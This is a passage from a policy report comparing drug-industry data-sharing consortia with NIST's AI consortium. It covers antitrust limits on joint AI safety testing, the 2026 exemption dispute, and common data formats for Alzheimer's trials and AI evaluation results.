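| Size | Separate groups, such as 17 companies in the safety testing consortium in 2010 and three in the one for polycystic kidney disease | One body of more than 280 organisations, with six task groups |
| Entry conditions | Vary by group; companies pay fees in some | Relevant expertise, NIST screening and a signed CRADA |
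| What members contribute | Data and staff time; contributors control access to their data | Expertise, data, models, products or facilities, with no set minimum |
| Tie to a decision | Tools can go to the FDA and EMA for qualification | Draft standards go to private bodies; no regulator is due to rule on a tool |
| Continuity | Same host since 2005 | Launched in 2024, then given a new name and aims in 2026 after a quiet period |

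The comparison makes C-Path look a little better than it should, because it sets a collection of small consortia against one large one. A NIST task group with a dozen active members might work much like a C-Path consortium, though the two would still differ in their members' obligations to each other and in who is waiting for the result.

Broad membership suits some of NIST's work. A documentation template is useful only if many kinds of organisation can fill it in, and a bank or a hospital will notice gaps that an AI developer would miss. Critics could also dismiss a standard written by only five developers as self-serving. Joining is also free, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026).

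A broad membership is more of a hindrance when building a shared evaluation. Most of the 280 members have no frontier model, so they have no results to pool. A developer that showed its test questions to a group this large would have to assume that some would leak. It would therefore make sense for the developer to contribute only what it was already willing to publish, so the consortium would add little.

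The kidney project does not fully support limiting membership to a small group that must contribute data. Merck and Novartis, which had suitable data and were willing to share it, supplied nearly all the studies, although the consortium had many other members. Requiring every member to contribute might have driven away companies with nothing useful to offer, or added weak studies to the submission. A founder probably needs firm promises from the two or three members with the best data more than a rule that everyone must contribute.

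Small groups also need outside oversight. In the kidney project, FDA reviewers overruled the companies on what counted as a false alarm. Three or four frontier developers working without outside reviewers would have a strong incentive to settle such questions in their own favour. A closed group of market leaders would also raise antitrust concerns.

NIST could combine the two approaches. According to PolicyRisk, NIST's 2026 notice already provides for separate national-security research groups, which members may join only at NIST's discretion and under extra security rules. NIST could set up a similar inner group for evaluation. Each developer in it would agree in writing to supply particular data, and the wider membership would review the methods. Developers already let the government examine their models under separate testing agreements with CAISI, which MeriTalk (2026) describes as the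 federal body responsible for evaluating frontier AI.

Continuity would be harder to arrange. C-Path's consortium took twelve years from launch to a qualified kidney test for human trials, while NIST's consortium has changed its name, aims and contract in under three. A developer considering handing over sensitive results has to ask who will control them after the next change of government, and a non-profit host such as MLCommons could offer more reassurance.

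## Cooperating within antitrust law

Competitors who form a consortium must comply with antitrust law, which prohibits companies from agreeing not to compete. Frontier developers must be especially careful, because an agreement among four or five of them can cover most of the market. In 2026, developers asked Washington for an exemption so that they could coordinate a slowdown, and four consumers sued, alleging that the companies had already agreed on one. Building shared evaluations carries much less legal risk than coordinating a slowdown.

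### What competitors may not agree on

The central US rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". A company acting alone cannot break it. If a developer delays a model because of its own test results, and a rival later delays one for similar reasons, neither has violated Section 1 unless they agreed to delay.

Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal in themselves, or *per se*. These are mainly agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output, and good motives are no defence. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of two developers that promise not to undercut each other's prices so that both can keep paying for safety research. A court could condemn that as price fixing without considering the research.

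Most other agreements fall under the *rule of reason*, where a court weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Safety may not count as one of those benefits. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that low bids would lead to unsafe work. Supporters of a 2026 bill to protect AI companies warn in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* that such arguments still do poorly under the rule of reason. Developers defending a joint evaluation would do better to argue that it avoids duplicated work and lets customers compare models.

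The kidney project would have been fairly easy to defend because Merck and Novartis pooled evidence on urine markers while each company could still decide on its own which drugs to drop. If they had agreed to abandon every compound that raised KIM-1, they would have been restricting output, even if the rule was sensible.

Companies can also risk antitrust liability by exchanging information, even without a formal agreement. A developer that knows a rival's future prices or release dates can adjust its own plans, and both may compete less. Sharing test results for unreleased models carries a similar risk, because a rival may guess that a launch is near.

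The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and state attorneys general enforce these rules. But private plaintiffs bring most antitrust suits and can win three times their losses, so a developer can't rely on a sympathetic administration to protect it from lawsuits.

### Protection for joint research

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984, after supporters argued that the threat of antitrust lawsuits was holding back American technology. It extended the act to joint production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004. Under the act, courts must judge joint research by the rule of reason. Partners that notify the Justice Department and the FTC can limit a plaintiff's award to actual losses instead of the usual triple damages. A venture that wins its case may recover its lawyers' fees.

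The act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information, so Felstead thinks developers could probably rely on it to design red-teaming methods together or share technical benchmarks. It does not cover exchanges of price, cost or marketing information that the research does not reasonably require, or agreements that restrict how members market or supply their products. It also protects only partners who make or carry out a contract, a condition that a signed consortium agreement would meet but a phone call between two researchers might not.

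A group that wants more certainty can describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department may reply that it does not presently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Even a favorable reply does not stop the department from changing its mind or a customer from suing. As of late 2025, no frontier developer seems to have asked for a letter. Felstead suggests that developers may have feared a noncommittal answer, which would add to the uncertainty and might invite an investigation.

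Lawyers could once also consult the guidelines on competitor collaboration that the two agencies issued in 2000. These described "safety zones" where the agencies would presume a collaboration was lawful. One covered groups with no more than 20 percent of a market, and another covered joint research when at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. Felstead doubts that either would have helped frontier developers much. A group that included the leaders would have more than 20 percent of the market, and it might struggle to name three comparable research efforts by others.

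The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they were no longer reliable, according to a law firm's alert, *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC chairman, said the previous administration had acted "entirely out of spite and resentment". In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on a replacement, with a deadline of 24 April. RAND and several other organisations urged them to address AI, but antitrust experts were still asking for guidance in November. The agencies have used narrower statements before, including one on collaboration during the COVID-19 pandemic, cited by the law firm Pillsbury.

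The European Union exempts categories of research agreement in advance, under Commission Regulation 2023/1066. For competitors, the exemption applies only if their combined market share is 25 percent or less, and it does not cover agreements to limit output. Companies above that share must assess for themselves whether their agreement is legal. The regulation is based on the idea that joint research helps most when the partners bring complementary skills or assets, as Merck and Novartis did when each supplied data on different markers.

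### Four kinds of cooperation

Sharing grading methods carries the least antitrust risk of the activities frontier developers might consider. Written criteria for recognising a dangerous answer contain no information about prices or launch plans, and each developer can still decide how to respond to its own model's score. The developers could do this work under a contract and notify the antitrust agencies.

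Testing each other's released models is nearly as safe, because rivals can already use those models and see what they do. Anthropic and OpenAI did this in 2025 without an exemption. Felstead thinks joint testing is generally unlikely to raise serious concerns, but he would also like developers to test each other's models before release. A neutral host could run those prerelease tests and return each developer's results only to that developer.

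The legality of agreeing on a minimum safety test before release is less clear. If developers publish a test and each decides whether to use it, the antitrust risk is low. If they promise one another not to release any model that fails, they are limiting what customers can buy. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, argues that even this can be lawful when done through a genuine standards body. About 600 private bodies set standards in the United States, and courts generally apply the rule of reason to them. In *Eliason*, for example, a federal appeals court upheld a sanitation foundation's construction standards for commercial refrigerators. Members of such a body may agree not to use a product that it has found unsafe.

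Hovenkamp's other cases show how companies abuse standards bodies. In *Allied Tube*, makers of steel electrical conduit organised votes in a fire-safety association to keep plastic conduit out of its code, regardless of the product's merits. Leading AI developers could similarly exclude start-ups by writing a test too expensive for them to run. A body that gave votes to outsiders and published its reasons would be easier to defend, which will matter for the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

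Agreeing to slow development is the riskiest, because it looks like a plain restriction of output. Felstead works through four versions of a pausing scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, in which developers stop work when a model shows dangerous abilities:

| Version | What happens | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
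| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to pause if one model fails | Considerable; a court could find it illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer hires the same auditor and promises to pause when told that any developer's model has failed | Still resembles a joint limit on output, but the developers could argue for the rule of reason |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation requires the pause | None |

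The auditor version is the most interesting for evaluation science because the same test could be harmless or legally risky, depending on what the companies promise to do in response to the results. An auditor that only reports scores is doing research, but if one company's failure obliges another to stop work, the scores have become part of an agreement on output.

### The exemption dispute of 2026

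Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 to protect some of this cooperation. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would let companies share information and assistance on six kinds of risk, including theft of models by hostile states, help with weapons of mass destruction, and loss of human control over AI. It also covers distillation by hostile states, which means training a new model on the outputs of someone else's.

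The bill goes further than its supporters' publicity might suggest. A second provision would let companies agree to delay or limit a model's development or release if they first notified the Justice Department in writing. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists only sharing threat information and assistance as things companies could do, and mentions "coordinated action" only when describing the notice requirement. The notices would be exempt from public disclosure, so customers might never learn why several products were late.

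The bill covers evaluating and testing for the risks it lists, so it would protect a shared test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, but not tests of medical accuracy or unfair bias. In a statement released by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), Google welcomed the chance to work with others on standards and benchmarks.

A company claiming the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that any other purpose was at most insubstantial. It would also need internal controls to limit other uses of what it received. Those conditions would be difficult to meet for elicitation methods, which can improve a product as well as a safety test.

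The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)*. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill at one stage of negotiations earlier in the year.

The argument intensified on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for developers to slow down together. Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Three days after the essay, Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules. Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls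 for AI antitrust exemptions* that Ferguson called this a personal opinion.

On 18 September four subscribers to AI services filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would make subscriptions worth less. They want triple damages and an injunction. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption, according to Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

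The complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes how the plaintiffs use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. They also cite OpenAI's policy chief, who said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. That remark may hurt the defendants more than the essay does, since a public proposal followed by public approval is not necessarily an agreement. If courts accept the waiver request as evidence, companies will have a reason not to ask for legal clarity in public.

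In October Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption would go well beyond the waiver for conversations that Amodei had described. The administration's "moat-digging" charge is that the leading companies want to protect themselves from competition. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, also opposed the request, telling a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

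In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published a survey of antitrust experts on how the law should treat companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety's sake. Most opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another, fearing a "slippery slope" without clear rules, was willing to consider an exemption. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the contributors itself, so the survey is at best a rough guide to expert opinion. But the question was about slowdowns, and experts who think existing law can handle those would presumably worry even less about shared tests.

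### Whether evaluation work needs a safe harbour

Felstead argues for clearer protection. He concedes that most safety collaboration is probably lawful already, but worries that cautious company lawyers will forbid it anyway. He proposes new guidelines with an explicit safe harbour for joint safety research, and wants the Justice Department to encourage developers to request review letters. He also suggests two changes to the law. One would exempt good-faith sharing of information about AI risks, modelled on a 2015 law on cybersecurity threats. The other would amend the research act to allow pauses in response to specific dangers, with a time limit and outside review.

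Some evidence suggests that the lawyers' caution is real. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been careful even in discussing how to identify distillation and, because of antitrust concerns, had not discussed how to counter it at all. The Just Security article also cites off-the-record remarks by developers' employees, which nobody else can check. Neither Meserole nor the article is a neutral source, since the Forum's members would benefit from an exemption and the article's authors helped develop an earlier version of the bill. Distillation is also an odd test of whether antitrust blocks safety work, because stopping it protects the companies' products from imitators.

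Felstead's critics hold different positions. Hovenkamp thinks existing law leaves room for a properly run standards body, but that a bare agreement to restrain innovation is unlikely to work. He argues that competitors would choose the most profitable pace rather than the best one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" but proposes a way to structure safety talks. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by the lawyer Evan Miller, argues that several existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. None of these arguments conflicts with Felstead's view that joint testing is probably legal. The disagreement is over pauses and how much certainty companies should have before they begin.

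Agency guidance would reduce the caution, but it would not have stopped *Buist*, because private plaintiffs brought that case. In cybersecurity, the agencies declared in 2014 that antitrust should not block the sharing of threat information, and Congress still thought it necessary to pass the 2015 law. Statutory protection is not permanent either. Political objections have helped delay that law's long-term renewal, according to ArcaMax, although a House draft would extend it through fiscal 2035.

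For evaluation science, the research act already offers most of what Felstead wants. Just Security objects that formal contracts are often too slow or unsuitable for AI security work. That objection is fair for an urgent warning but much weaker for a shared grading method that takes a year to build, because the consortium has time to sign a contract and notify the agencies. It can also keep prices and release dates out of its meetings and let each member decide when to launch. A developer that still refuses to share its grading criteria probably has commercial reasons as well as legal ones.

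Antitrust law becomes a more serious obstacle when members want to compare unreleased models or promise to act on the results. A neutral host can reduce the risk of comparing models by controlling who sees the scores. The risk of promising to act is harder to address by contract, and developers who want a binding slowdown would be safest if a government required it.

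## Agreeing common data formats

Companies that have permission to share data may still be unable to combine it. When drug companies tried to pool their Alzheimer's trials, they found that each had recorded the same measurements using its own names, codes and date formats. They had to agree on a common format before they could pool the data. AI developers who want to compare evaluation results also need a common format, but they have made less progress towards one.

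### One memory test, seven forms

Trials of dementia drugs most often measure success with the ADAS-Cog, a set of short tests such as recalling words, naming objects and following commands. Its content varied between companies, although so many trials used it that researchers had assumed it was the same everywhere. C-Path's Alzheimer's consortium, then called the Coalition Against Major Diseases, compared forms from seven companies. *Accelerating drug development for Alzheimer's disease through the use of data standards* (Neville, Kopko and colleagues, 2017) reports that four forms had 13 items, two had 12 and one had 11.

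The order of the items differed too. The seventh item tested orientation (such as knowing the month) on four of the forms and word recognition on the other three, so an analyst who stacked the seven "item 7" columns would have mixed scores for two abilities. The companies also used different word lists. *Administration and scoring variance on the ADAS-Cog* (2008), a survey of 26 people who give the test, found that scoring rules varied as well.

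According to Alzforum's *DC* (2010), a news series about a meeting of the consortium, companies coded even simple facts such as age and sex differently from one FDA submission to the next. The agency had "warehouses" of trial data that it could not use together.

### How the CDISC format works

The Clinical Data Interchange Standards Consortium (CDISC), a non-profit, has developed free data standards for medical research since 1997. Its main format for trial results is the Study Data Tabulation Model, or SDTM.

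SDTM gives each kind of observation its own table. Patients' age and sex go in a table called DM, side effects in AE, laboratory results in LB, and questionnaires and cognitive tests in QS. Within each table, the columns have fixed names. In QS, for example, QSCAT holds the name of the test, QSTESTCD a short code for the item, QSTEST the item's full name, QSSTRESN the numeric result and QSDY the day of the study. ATRI, an Alzheimer's research institute, explains that an item code can have at most eight characters and cannot start with a number, so that software can turn the codes into column headings.

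A controlled vocabulary then limits what people may enter in some of the columns. CDISC's *QS Terminology* (2012) assigns the code ADCOR to orientation, ADCRL to word recall and ADCCMD to commands, so a company can't write "Item 7" or use its own abbreviation instead.

Suppose two patients in different trials each get three of the eight orientation questions wrong, twelve weeks after their first dose. Their records might look like this:

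| | Trial A | Trial B | Both after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | ADAS-Cog | Cognitive battery | QSCAT: ADAS-COG |
| Item | Item 7 | Orient_total | QSTESTCD: ADCOR; QSTEST: Orientation |
| Score | 3 errors | 5 of 8 correct | QSSTRESN: 3 |
| Time | 26 March 2007 (first dose 1 January) | 84 days after first dose | QSDY: 85 |

The study day is 85 because the day of the first dose counts as day 1. After conversion, an analyst can stack the two rows and find every orientation score in every trial by searching for one code. C-Path aligned the 11 items that all the trials shared and recorded how each trial had presented them.

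Converting data to a common format does not make the original measurements alike. If one trial used harder words, its patients would still score worse under ADCRL. Neville and colleagues warn against confusing a data standard with a protocol standard, which specifies how to take the measurement. C-Path's consortium still has this problem with brain scans for tau, a protein linked to Alzheimer's. Research centres use different tracers, scanners and analysis methods, so the results "cannot currently be meaningfully compared or combined", according to the Critical Path Institute's *Critical Path for Alzheimer's Disease*. A separate working group is testing a common scale for these results.

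### Writing the Alzheimer's standard

SDTM originally covered mainly safety data, such as side effects and vital signs, which are similar in every disease. It had no terms for measures specific to Alzheimer's. C-Path's consortium wanted to pool the records of patients who had received a placebo and asked CDISC to help write a common format for those records, according to Alzforum's *New AD Data Standard*.

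The consortium's scientists listed the measurements that Alzheimer's trials needed and compared their list with the data dictionaries of a large public study of the disease. They worked with CDISC's specialists to draw diagrams showing how researchers take each measurement and which details can change the result. The specialists then fitted those details into SDTM tables, and outside reviewers commented on the draft.

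CDISC published the first version of its Alzheimer's standard, its first for a particular disease, in September 2011. It covered the ADAS-Cog test, proteins in spinal fluid and a gene that affects the risk of Alzheimer's. A second version in 2013 added brain scans and the handling of spinal fluid samples. By January 2017 CDISC had written guides for 27 conditions.

Converting data from old trials to a common format took much more work than using the format from the start of new ones. In *Coalition Against Major Diseases (CAMD) Alzheimer's Clinical Trial Database*, Compton says that nine companies agreed to share data from 22 trials, which were not in a common format. In the early stages, scientists at each company converted their own data, so the companies that shared the most data had the most work. Compton called the process "resource intensive" and advised consortia to convert only the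 data they need. Enrique Avilés of the Critical Path Institute (C-Path) told Alzforum that using the format from the start of a trial takes no more effort than using any other. The database has since grown to 12,811 patients from 36 trials, according to C-Path's *Critical Path For Alzheimer's Disease (CPAD) Database*, and it supplied data for a model of how the disease progresses.

### From encouragement to requirement

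The FDA had strongly encouraged companies to use SDTM since 2004, but only about half of the trial datasets it received in 2010 and 2011 were in that format. Academic groups had less reason to switch, since many never submit data to a regulator. A leading network of university trial centres told Alzforum that it had no plans to adopt the Alzheimer's standard. At the consortium's 2010 meeting, some scientists wanted public funders to make common standards a condition of their grants, because researchers tend to resist even excellent ones.

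The FDA eventually made the format compulsory. It published the rule in December 2014 and gave companies two years to prepare. According to the FDA's *eCTD Study Data Standards Webinar Oct 2016* (2016), the requirement applied to studies that started after 17 December 2016 if a company used them to seek approval for a drug. A year later the FDA extended the requirement to applications to begin testing a commercial drug in people. The agency may now refuse to consider an application whose data do not conform, as the FDA's *Study Data for Submission to CDER and CBER* explains.

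The FDA waited twelve years between encouraging the format and requiring it. This slow pace gave companies time to find gaps, such as the missing Alzheimer's terms, before a mistake could delay a drug. The record also suggests that not everyone will adopt a format just because it is good.

### What an AI result needs to be comparable

AI developers usually report an evaluation as a percentage, which can leave out as much information as "item 7" did. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Meta's LLaMA 65B, which has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same multiple-choice benchmark. The difference came from the evaluation harness, the software that gives the model the questions and grades its answers.

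To compare two results, a reader needs at least the following:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version | A developer may update a model without changing its name |
| Prompt | Wording and worked examples affect the answers |
| Tools | Web search or the ability to run code can make a task much easier |
| Token budget | Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes; a larger budget lets it work for longer |
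| Number of attempts | More attempts give more chances to succeed |
| Grader | A person, a program and another model may mark the same answer differently |
| Exclusions | Leaving out broken or refused questions changes the percentage |
| Raw transcripts | Others can check what the model actually did |

Batzner and colleagues showed why transcripts are useful by rerunning three models on fourteen benchmarks and comparing the answers with those in HELM, Stanford University's public collection of evaluation results. On one reasoning test, HELM's records for a model called Pythia contained only empty answers, all graded zero. The rerun produced real answers, a few of them correct. A reader who saw only HELM's score would have concluded that Pythia was very bad at the test. On another benchmark, the two runs had used different questions even though both followed the same procedure.

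An analyst can't fix such differences with a standard correction. In one set of results that Batzner and colleagues examined, switching to a different agent program (the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps) substantially raised the accuracy of one version of Claude Opus and lowered that of another.

### One attempt or four

The number of attempts can more than double a score. Suppose a model has a 40 percent chance of solving a task each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails four times in a row is 0.6⁴, or about 13 percent. If an evaluator counts the best of four attempts, the model's chance of success is

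1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.87

One developer could therefore report 40 percent and another 87 percent for the same model on the same task, and both would be correct. The higher figure is more relevant to an attacker who can try four ways of breaking into a computer and see which one works. The lower figure is more relevant to a customer who asks for legal advice and can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

Readers can't convert between single-attempt and best-of-four scores if they know only the average over many tasks. For example, a model could average 40 percent on single attempts by solving half the tasks 80 percent of the time and never solving the rest. Its best-of-four score would be 0.5 × (1 − 0.2⁴), or about 50 percent. A useful record therefore gives the result of every attempt at every task.

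### The current candidates

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's free software for running evaluations, keeps a log of each run. Batzner and colleagues count it among three widely used evaluation frameworks, along with HELM and a harness from the research group EleutherAI. The non-profit Arcadia Impact used Inspect to test Grok 2 on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and the EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore* lists that test with the exact version of Inspect used. But the three frameworks save their results in incompatible formats, so an Inspect log is easy to compare only with other Inspect logs.

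The EvalEval Coalition, a research group hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI, is trying to bridge them. In February 2026 it launched Every Eval Ever, a shared format and public database for evaluation results. Each record covers who ran the test, which model they tested, how they accessed it, the settings, and how to interpret the score. An optional second file can hold every question and answer, including an agent's use of tools. Free converters translate results from all three frameworks into the shared format, much as the drug companies relabelled their old trials.

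By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models. Those totals overstate adoption by developers, because contributors can copy scores from leaderboards and papers without involving the developer. Researchers at IBM, Meta and Hugging Face co-wrote the paper, but none at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google did. Drupal, an outside project that makes website-building software, has proposed using the format for its own AI tests.

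Many of the records are also incomplete. On average across the 31 source formats, only 23 percent of entries give the token limit and 27 percent name the service that ran the model. The coalition allows these gaps because a stricter rule would exclude a large share of existing results. That is sensible for an archive, but a developer could adopt the format and still omit information that a rival needs to interpret the score.

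NIST's documentation cards, templates that one of its task groups is preparing, are at an earlier stage. NIST's July 2026 description of them includes neither a draft nor a list of adopters. Cards would probably work best as summaries alongside detailed logs.

### Whether AI changes too fast to standardise

The speed at which AI tests change is a good reason not to standardize the tasks, but a much weaker reason not to standardize how results are recorded. Some developers may doubt that any standard could last, since a benchmark that is hard this year may be easy next year, and a committee could spend most of that time arguing over the questions. The Alzheimer's standard specified where companies should record the score, not which words they should read to patients. An AI format can likewise use the same fields for a chemistry quiz and a week-long programming project, since both have a model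 version, a grader and a number of attempts.

Recording standards have to change, though more slowly than tasks. The Alzheimer's standard needed a second version within two years, as trials moved to earlier stages of the disease and relied more on brain scans. Every Eval Ever can describe single questions, conversations and agents that use tools, but it only partly supports tests in which several agents work together. In the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, a commenter asked how to record systems that pass work from one model to another and was told that a more modular version would cover them. New versions add fields without altering old records.

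The FDA's timetable would be too slow for AI evaluation. The agency gives at least a year's notice before requiring a new version of a data standard and two years before requiring an entirely new one. A frontier developer can release several models in that time. An AI consortium would do better to keep a short list of compulsory fields that rarely changes and add optional fields as new kinds of test appear.

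Government testers already agree on much of what such a list should contain. The UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises discussions among government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union. The institutes agreed that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, describe the elicitation used in each evaluation, and check the quality of their results, for instance by analysing transcripts. They did not agree on how flexible a reporting template should be.

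Getting developers to fill in the fields is likely to be harder than choosing which fields to include. No regulator can reject an AI result for a missing token budget the way the FDA can reject a drug application, but a consortium could refuse to count incomplete results in its own joint tests. Complying would take developers little work if they saved the settings as they ran each test, and much more if they waited. Drug companies could convert old trials because they had kept the forms. If the settings behind an AI score are lost, someone would have to run the test again, assuming the model is still available. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the runs in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting the extra cost of agents or failed attempts.

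Every Eval Ever's two-file design would suit developers that want to keep their elicitation methods private. They could share the summary record with the other members and give the transcripts to a neutral host, which would check that the two match.

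## Pooling trial data to model Alzheimer's disease

After drug companies converted the data from their old Alzheimer's trials to a common format, C-Path's Alzheimer's consortium, the Coalition Against Major Diseases, used the records to build a trial simulator. The program predicts how a proposed trial is likely to turn out, so a company can compare designs before it enrols anyone. Both the FDA and the EMA endorsed the simulator in 2013.

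C-Path formed the coalition in 2008 with a health policy centre at the Brookings Institution. Drug companies, patient groups, academic scientists, both regulators and two NIH institutes took part, according to *Alzheimer's disease patient groups derived from a multivariate analysis*. Nearly every new Alzheimer's drug was failing at the time. *Effective Data Sharing as a Conduit for Advancing Medical Product Development* (Karpen, White and colleagues, 2021) cites a failure rate of 99.6 percent between 2002 and 2012.

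When a trial failed, the company often could not tell whether its drug was useless or the trial had been too small or too short to detect a benefit. Designing the trial with a simulator can make bad design a less likely explanation. Klaus Romero of C-Path, who co-led the project, went further in Alzforum's *AD Trial Simulation Tool Receives Regulators’ Blessings*, claiming that if a trial designed with the simulator fails, "it fails because the drug is flawed". That claim is too strong, since a well-designed trial can still test the wrong dose.

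### Why companies shared their control arms

Members contributed only the records of their control arms, the patients who received a placebo or standard care. These records show how fast patients decline, how much they improve at first on a placebo, and how many leave the trial early, but they contain almost nothing about the contributing company's drug.

Karpen and colleagues, who all work at C-Path, write that companies sharing trial data worry mainly that someone may find new problems with a drug's safety or effectiveness and that competitors may gain access to the data. Leaving out the treated patients largely removes the first worry and reduces the second. Each company also learns whether its own placebo patients were typical, which it could not find out alone.

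Each contributor's contract must at least let C-Path keep a copy of the data, merge it with other datasets and send the result to regulators. Many drug companies let outsiders view trial data through online portals but do not let them copy it. Researchers can sometimes do useful analysis that way, but they cannot merge datasets that have to stay on separate systems.

Because the coalition shared only control arms, its database contained no information about how any drug changes the disease, and the team had to get that information elsewhere.

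### Three sources of data

In *The Future Is Now*, Romero, Ito and colleagues (2015) describe how the team combined its members' records with data from the published literature and the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI). ADNI is an observational study that public agencies, drug companies and non-profits launched in 2003 with $60 million for five years.

| Source | What it contained | What the team used it for |
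|---|---|---|
| Members' control arms | Individual records of 3,179 patients from nine trials | Placebo effect, dropout and differences between patients |
| ADNI | Repeated scores for 186 patients with mild Alzheimer's | The natural course of the disease |
| 73 publications | Average results for groups, covering about 20,000 patients | Effects of existing drugs and differences between trials |

The 20,000 figure is approximate. Romero and colleagues give 19,972 patients, but that number matches an earlier review of only 52 trials. The EMA's *Qualification opinion of a novel data driven model of disease progression* (2013) counts 27,895 patients in the 73 studies, including 17,235 in groups the team analysed. The EMA's figures are probably better because they describe the data the coalition submitted.

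Individual records and published averages are hard to combine. An average can show that patients on a drug scored two points better than patients on a placebo, but not how much the patients differed from one another. The team fitted one statistical model to both kinds of data, using the individual records for the variation between patients and the publications for the drug effects. *Applications of Model-Based Meta-Analysis in Drug Development* warns that this approach can introduce bias, because the patients behind a published average may not represent everyone with the disease.

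The team left some potentially useful information out of the pooled data. Companies had recorded patients' education so differently that the team could not reconcile it, even with the common format. They had also collected brain scans and spinal fluid measurements too inconsistently to include.

### How the model predicts a patient's score

The model predicts the total score on the 11 ADAS-Cog items that all the trials shared. Scores run from 0 to 70, and higher scores mean worse cognition. A straight line would describe decline on this scale poorly, because it would eventually pass 70 and because patients tend to worsen slowly at first, faster in the middle of the scale and slowly again near the top.

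Statisticians can handle this by converting each score to a *logit*:

logit = ln(score ÷ (70 − score))

The logit has no upper or lower limit, so the team could let it rise in a straight line over time. Converting the line back into scores produces an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 70. In its simplest form, the natural course of the disease is:

logit at time t = starting logit + slope × t

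Take an illustrative patient who starts with a score of 25 and has a slope of 0.25 a year. The starting logit is ln(25 ÷ 45), or about −0.588. After 18 months it has risen by 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, to −0.213. Converting back gives

score = 70 ÷ (1 + e^0.213) ≈ 31.3

The patient has therefore worsened by 6.3 points. If a drug halves the slope, the logit reaches only −0.400 and the score is about 28.1.

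The team actually used a slightly more flexible curve, whose steepest part need not be exactly halfway up the scale. It also added random variation between patients, between trials and from one visit to the next. It modeled the variation between visits with a distribution that cannot produce impossible scores, such as 73 or −2.

**The placebo effect.** Patients who join a trial often improve for a while even if they receive no active drug. The team described this with a Bateman function, which is the difference between two fading exponentials:

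placebo effect = A × (e^(−k₁t) − e^(−k₂t)), where k₂ is larger than k₁

Both exponentials equal 1 at the start, so the effect begins at zero. The second fades faster, so the effect grows to a peak and then disappears. The model subtracts the effect from the logit because a lower score is better.

It is difficult to measure how the placebo effect fades. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Testing whether the progression of Alzheimer’s disease changes*, could not fit a Bateman function to average results from 140 trials, partly because some trials lasted less than 12 weeks, so they used a placebo effect that rises and then levels off. The coalition had individual records from longer trials, which gave it a better chance of seeing the effect fade.

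**Differences between patients.** The team let the rate of decline vary with age, sex, initial severity and APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's. Younger patients declined faster. A 69-year-old lost almost a point a year more than an 80-year-old. Men declined somewhat faster than women. Romero and colleagues report that people with APOE4 declined faster than those without it, but the EMA's reviewers saw clearly faster decline only in people with two copies, and little difference between those with one copy and those with none.

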